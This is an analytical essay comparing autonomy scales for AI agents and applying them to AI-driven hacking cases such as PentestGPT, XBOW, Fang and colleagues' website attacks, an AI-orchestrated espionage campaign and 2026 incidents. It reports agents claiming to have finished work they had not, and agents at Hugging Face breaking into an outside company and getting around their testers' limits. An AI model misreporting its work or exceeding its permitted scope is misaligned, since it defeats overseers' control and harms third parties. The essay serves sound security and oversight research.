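In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A strong model that must consult its user before every action therefore has less autonomy than a weak one whose developers leave it alone with a simple task.

The other three scales borrow from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, grades security tools by how much of the planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating (applying countermeasures) they do themselves. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, writes about robots and software agents as members of a team, and expects an agent at level 3 or above to decide for itself when to hand control back to a person. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, grade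 systems that look for software flaws by the work left for people.

| Level | Feng and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | Mirsky | Lbath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A person works without any tools | The system repeats a fixed sequence | The system contributes nothing |
| 1 | Operator: the user plans and calls on the agent for help | A person makes every decision, using ordinary tools | The agent supports a person's actions | The system advises, and a person acts |
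| 2 | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over | The AI helps to plan, and a person acts | The agent handles well-defined sub-tasks | The system carries out steps that a person specifies |
| 3 | Consultant: the agent does most of the work and asks for advice | The AI runs whole attacks in well-defined situations, and a person handles exceptions | The agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over | The agent plans and runs the task, but a person prepares the target or helps when it is stuck |
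| 4 | Approver: the user only removes obstacles and approves important actions | The AI covers the whole job, including countermeasures, under supervision | The agent works alone within limits, and a person can override it | The agent completes the task on a given target without intervention |
| 5 | Observer: the user can only watch or switch the agent off | The AI does everything in all conditions | The agent works alone in all conditions | The agent chooses its own work across many targets over long periods |

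Level 2 means opposite things on two of the scales. Mayoral-Vilches has the AI plan and a person act, while Lbath and colleagues have a person plan and the system act. Mayoral-Vilches puts PentestGPT at level 2, but on Lbath and colleagues' scale it belongs at level 1, because it advised a person who performed every action. PentestGPT fits none of the roles that Feng and colleagues describe, because its testers typed all the commands but were not supposed to decide anything.

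The scales also differ on whether a developer can choose how autonomous an agent is. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a developer can raise an agent's level just by removing the approval steps. Mirsky's level 3 also requires judgment, which a developer can't add just by changing the agent's permissions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied Mirsky's scale to agents that ran around the clock for two weeks with email accounts and unrestricted command lines. Despite this freedom, the researchers, who included Mirsky, placed the agents at level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. In several cases, the agents also reported finishing work they had not finished. An agent that gets stuck and waits does not reach level 3 either, because that level requires it to notice the problem and start the handover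 itself.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of autonomy by how much authority people give a system, whatever model it runs on. Feng and colleagues take the same approach. In the research the survey covers, attacking agents were more autonomous than defending agents, which often need human approval before they act. This gap probably reflects what a company will let software do to its own network more than any difference in skill.

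None of these levels measures how much damage an agent can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the levels of Feng and colleagues and adds a separate scale for an agent's reach. An agent's design determines whether a person must approve an action, but not whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. An agent that deletes files on a disposable test machine can have the same autonomy as one that deletes a company's records.

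Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The level they assign depends heavily on the threshold. In the AutoPenBench experiment, GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks alone and 64% when a person set one sub-task at a time. It would be at level 5 if the threshold were 20%, but well below that if the threshold were 60%.

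### Automation and autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches, of the robotics company Alias Robotics, argues that security companies confuse automation with autonomy, which roboticists keep separate. Automation means carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, as a welding robot does, while autonomy means adapting to situations that the designers did not program for. A customer who mistakes an automated tool for an autonomous one may stop supervising it just when it meets something unfamiliar.

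The main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of security flaws. Its maker said it was fully autonomous and needed no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches counts that review as human participation. In this view, a system can't be level 5 if a person can veto the result at any point, and it can't be above level 3 if it requires a human click.

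Lbath and colleagues place XBOW at their level 4, because having a person check results afterwards does not lower the grade. They use a separate scale for how often the results hold up, and a level counts only if most of them do. They report that the companies on HackerOne judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine.

Their rule is better for deciding who did the hacking, because a review done after the hacking cannot have helped with it. XBOW's maker also says it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so the review is weak evidence that the system needed help. But if the reviewers removed any bad reports, the 72% reflects the work of both XBOW and its staff.

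Mayoral-Vilches applies the stricter standard unevenly. The table of levels puts CAI, a tool from Mayoral-Vilches's own team, at level 4, although a human supervisor oversees its choices and the team calls it "semi-autonomous" in practice. The scale also suits agents that only attack poorly, because an agent moves from level 3 to level 4 by applying countermeasures. An attacker has no reason to repair the victim's system, so such an agent stays at level 3 however independent it becomes.

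### Four hard cases

A computer worm uses a built-in exploit to copy itself from machine to machine, and nobody relays its commands or approves its next victim. If human involvement were the only test, a worm would rank at the top of any autonomy scale. Feng and colleagues avoid this result only because they define an agent as software that contains an AI model. Mirsky's level 0 fits the worm much better. The example given for that level is a factory arm that goes through its motions even when the part it should be assembling is missing.

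*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) grades autonomy by how little a person intervenes and by the variety of conditions in which the system works properly. A worm does very well on the first measure but very badly on the second, because it works only on machines with the one flaw it was built to exploit. It can still do great damage, so a low grade for autonomy does not mean a system is safe.

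In the website study, GPT-4 was left alone for ten minutes on a site chosen for it. It is at level 5, the highest, under Feng and colleagues' definitions because the user could only observe, but at level 3 under Mayoral-Vilches's. The agent adapted more than a worm does, but only on fifteen prepared sites, a narrow range of conditions.

Feng and colleagues start from a definition in robotics that requires a system to work without an operator "for a protracted period of time". The agent's ten-minute limit hardly meets that requirement, but the limit came from OpenAI's software and not from any need for help. The experiment therefore does not show how long the agent could have kept working usefully.

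One successful attack in Fang and colleagues' study of one-day vulnerabilities took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating the website. A system that needs one approval per hundred actions would have needed only one approval for the entire attack.

When a system stops for approval matters more than how often it stops. A person asked to approve every hundredth action may approve a harmless page request and never see the exploit, whereas a person asked just before the exploit decides whether the attack happens. On Mirsky's scale, a stop that people scheduled is compatible with level 2, while an agent that decides for itself when to ask could reach level 3. Feng and colleagues would place the system at level 4 if it asks about consequential actions. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

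Requiring a person to approve every action can lower a system's autonomy grade even if the system still plans the attack itself. *AutoPentest* describes a penetration-testing system built on GPT-4o. Its developers had a person check the shell commands for safety, but the system can also run without that check, and it plans the attack itself either way. Feng and colleagues associate this kind of control with their lowest level of autonomy, yet the same software would be at or near their highest level without it.

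Only Lbath and colleagues reserve a level of autonomy for agents that pick their own targets. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even their level 5 agent works on a task someone gave it. Mayoral-Vilches's table has no column for choosing targets. Mirsky includes the freedom to generate and revise goals in full autonomy, but separately requires the agent to work alone in all conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance and treats the ability to form objectives as part of a different dimension.

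Picking a target can also take very little intelligence, since a worm may do it by trying network addresses at random. Lbath and colleagues deal with this by requiring that a level 5 agent also recover from its own failures.

### The argument behind "autonomously"

The dispute over Fang and colleagues' two papers of 2024 is easier to follow as a short argument:

1. No person intervened while the agent was running.
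2. A system that acts without human intervention is autonomous.
3. Therefore, the agent hacked autonomously.

The papers support the first premise well. In the website study, Fang and colleagues contrast their agents with chatbots and human assistants, which receive feedback from a person. In the one-day study, they contrast their work with research on "human uplift", in which a chatbot helps someone hack. In both papers, "autonomously" mainly means that there was no such person.

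Rohlf rejects the second premise but does not dispute the first. In the reply to the one-day study, Rohlf takes "autonomously exploiting" to imply that an agent can find flaws and generate exploits for them, and describes what GPT-4 did as software automation. Mayoral-Vilches's distinction between automation and autonomy, though made about commercial products, also contradicts the second premise, because a welding robot works all day without intervention but is automated, not autonomous.

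The argument works for one meaning of the word and fails for three others.

| Meaning of "autonomous" | Is the second premise true? | Website study | One-day study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without human input | Yes, by definition | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts to what it finds | No, a worm runs alone without adapting | To some extent | To some extent |
| Works out the attack for itself | No, a system can run alone on knowledge that people supplied | Partly, with the help of six documents | Unproven, because it had descriptions and could look up exploits |
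| Chooses its own target or goal | No, a system can run alone on an assignment | No | No |

Under the first meaning, the argument is sound, but its conclusion adds nothing to its first premise. That meaning is also easy to satisfy, since sqlmap, one of the tools Rohlf wanted for comparison, can work through an attack by itself once somebody points it at a website.

Autonomy in the second sense needs separate evidence. The website study provides some, because GPT-4 sometimes changed its attack in response to what a site returned, which makes it more autonomous than a worm. But GPT-4 also missed attacks it was capable of, so the evidence supports only a modest claim of autonomy.

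Most of the quarrel concerns the third meaning. Fang and colleagues' titles say that agents "can autonomously" do something and Rohlf's say that they cannot, but both can be right because they use "autonomously" differently. Fang and colleagues state their meaning in the abstract of the website paper, "without human feedback", but the title leaves this out, so a reader who sees only the title will probably assume more autonomy than that. Rohlf's warning against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI" is good advice, but it concerns the value of the result, not who did the work.

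### Who did which job

The table below shows whether people or the model did each of the six jobs in eleven cases, because a single grade would hide which jobs people did. "Shared" means that both contributed substantially, and a dash means that the job did not arise.

| Case | Setting the goal | Choosing the target | Supplying knowledge | Choosing the next step | Carrying it out | Judging success |
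|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (2023) | Person | Person | Model | Model | Person | Shared |
| ChaosGPT (2023) | Person | – | Model | Model | Model | – |
| Contest puzzles, automated loop (2024) | Person | Person | Shared | Model | Model | Person |
| Fifteen test websites (2024) | Person | Person | Shared | Model | Model | Person |
| One-day vulnerabilities (2024) | Person | Person | Shared | Model | Model | Person |
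| State-linked hackers with chat accounts (2024) | Person | Person | Shared | Person | Person | Person |
| Espionage campaign (2025) | Person | Shared | Model | Shared | Model | Shared |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face (July 2026) | Shared | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Mythos 5 and the software maintainer (July 2026) | Shared | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Attacks on online shops (autumn 2026) | Person | Shared | Model | Model | Model | Model |
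| Google's "exploit_agent" case (November 2026) | Person | Shared | Model | Model | Model | Model |

Several cells are open to dispute:

- **Goal, in the July 2026 cases.** People set the exercises, but the agents adopted the further aim of attacking an outsider. Anyone who looks only at the final purpose would write "person".
- **Target, in the espionage campaign.** According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people entered the organisations to attack, and Claude then chose among the systems it discovered inside their networks.
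- **Target, in the autumn 2026 cases.** The agents attacking shops added connected systems to the sites people gave them. "Shared" is less certain in Google's case, where the evidence that people set the scope is indirect.
- **Target, for the state-linked hackers.** The North Korean group had models suggest names, but people made the choice.
- **Knowledge, in the one-day study.** If the agent copied published exploits, "person" would be closer to the truth.
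- **Knowledge, in the attacks on shops.** The operator's short note on tactics is too little to count as a substantial share.
- **Next step, on the fifteen websites.** The researchers' general advice on when to change course is also too little to count.
- **Judging success, in the contest puzzles.** A program did the checking, but people had given it the answers.
- **Judging success, in the attacks on shops.** Some of the agents' reports may be wrong, but the cell records who judged, not how well.

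Even if every cell were settled, the cases could not be put in a single order from least to most autonomous. GPT-4 chose all its own steps on the fifteen websites but relied on documents that people had selected. In the espionage campaign, Claude needed much less outside knowledge and chose some of its targets, but had to wait for approval at important points. Neither is ahead in every column, so deciding which was more autonomous overall requires judging how much each job counts. Every numbered scale has that judgment built in.

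Graders can also disagree. Two of the SoK paper's authors independently rated the steps in their survey and gave the same level to 88% of the steps they both rated. Earlier, before they had spelled out their preferences, they agreed with the paper's automated rating system on only 10 of 16 recent ratings.

### Three cases on the published scales

| Case | Feng and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | Mirsky | Lbath and colleagues |
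|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on fifteen test websites | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4, on a benchmark only |
| Espionage campaign | 4 | 3 at most | 2 | Up to 4 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 5 | 3 | Unclear | 5 |

Lbath and colleagues assigned the last of these grades themselves. The others apply the published definitions.

Feng and colleagues' scale grades autonomy by the user's role. It gives the highest grade to both GPT-4's short runs of 2024 and the intrusion at Hugging Face, because nobody was involved while the agents worked. That describes both cases correctly, but it leaves out the choice of target, which made the intrusion alarming. Mayoral-Vilches's scale also grades the two cases equally, because neither agent applied countermeasures.

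Lbath and colleagues treat results on targets that researchers built for a test as supporting evidence only, so the website study could not establish level 4 by itself. They date level 4 on real software to the middle of 2025. They find that language models in 2024 mostly carried out individual steps in processes designed by people, although the first agents that could plan a whole task appeared that year. Someone who relied on user roles would say that the highest level of autonomy had arrived by February 2024.

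The espionage campaign's grade depends on which stages of an attack a scale covers. Lbath and colleagues' scale covers finding a flaw and proving that it is real, but not the intrusion that follows. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a flaw, wrote an exploit and confirmed that it would work before asking for approval to use it. The human decision therefore came just after the stages that the scale covers, which would make the campaign level 4. That grade also requires most of Claude's findings to have been correct, and Anthropic doesn't report what share were. Shahriar and colleagues include the intrusion in their scale, and their level 2 of 3, which requires approval at critical decision points, describes the campaign almost exactly.

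Mirsky's scale is hard to apply to the agents at Hugging Face. Many of them discussed tasks that no model had solved, and reporting this to their testers would have been the kind of handover level 3 requires. Breaking into another company instead suggests a low grade. But Mirsky also assumes that every agent above level 0 stays committed to cooperating with its teammates, and agents that get around their testers' limits don't meet that condition.

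### Why a percentage misleads

The best-known figure for autonomy is Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, with people contributing 10–20% of the total effort. The same document gives two examples with working times:

| Stage | Claude's work | The operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
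| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If we pair the short times with each other and the long times with each other, the operators accounted for about 3–5% of the working time, well below 10–20% for the same division of labour. If we count only the approvals to exploit a flaw and to take data, their share was 100%.

Counting actions makes the problem worse, because a clumsy agent looks more autonomous than an efficient one. If people make 5 decisions while an agent takes 500 actions, their share is about 1%. If the agent takes 5,000 actions to achieve the same thing, their share falls to about 0.1%, even though they still made 5 decisions. In GPT-4's SQL union attack on a test website, about 14% of the tool calls were dead ends, all of which would count as the model's work.

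Sorting the actions by type does not show how autonomous an attack was, because an attack steered by a person and one steered by a model can use the same techniques in the same proportions. In a later analysis of how attackers misuse its models, Anthropic matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. But the catalogue has no entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack and changes its plan along the way.

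The intrusions in the espionage campaign required both somebody to name the targets and something to do the hacking. When two contributions are both necessary, no percentage correctly describes how much of the outcome each one caused, just as you can't say what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

A small human share of the work can also mean that people had very little control. Feng and colleagues worry that people who only approve will stop paying attention and agree to everything. Contest participants who passed commands between an AI assistant and a computer rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. If the operators of the espionage campaign behaved the same way, their approvals were close to a formality, but if they regularly held Claude back, they were running the attack. Anthropic does not report how often they refused, which would be better evidence of who was in charge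 than the 80–90% figure.
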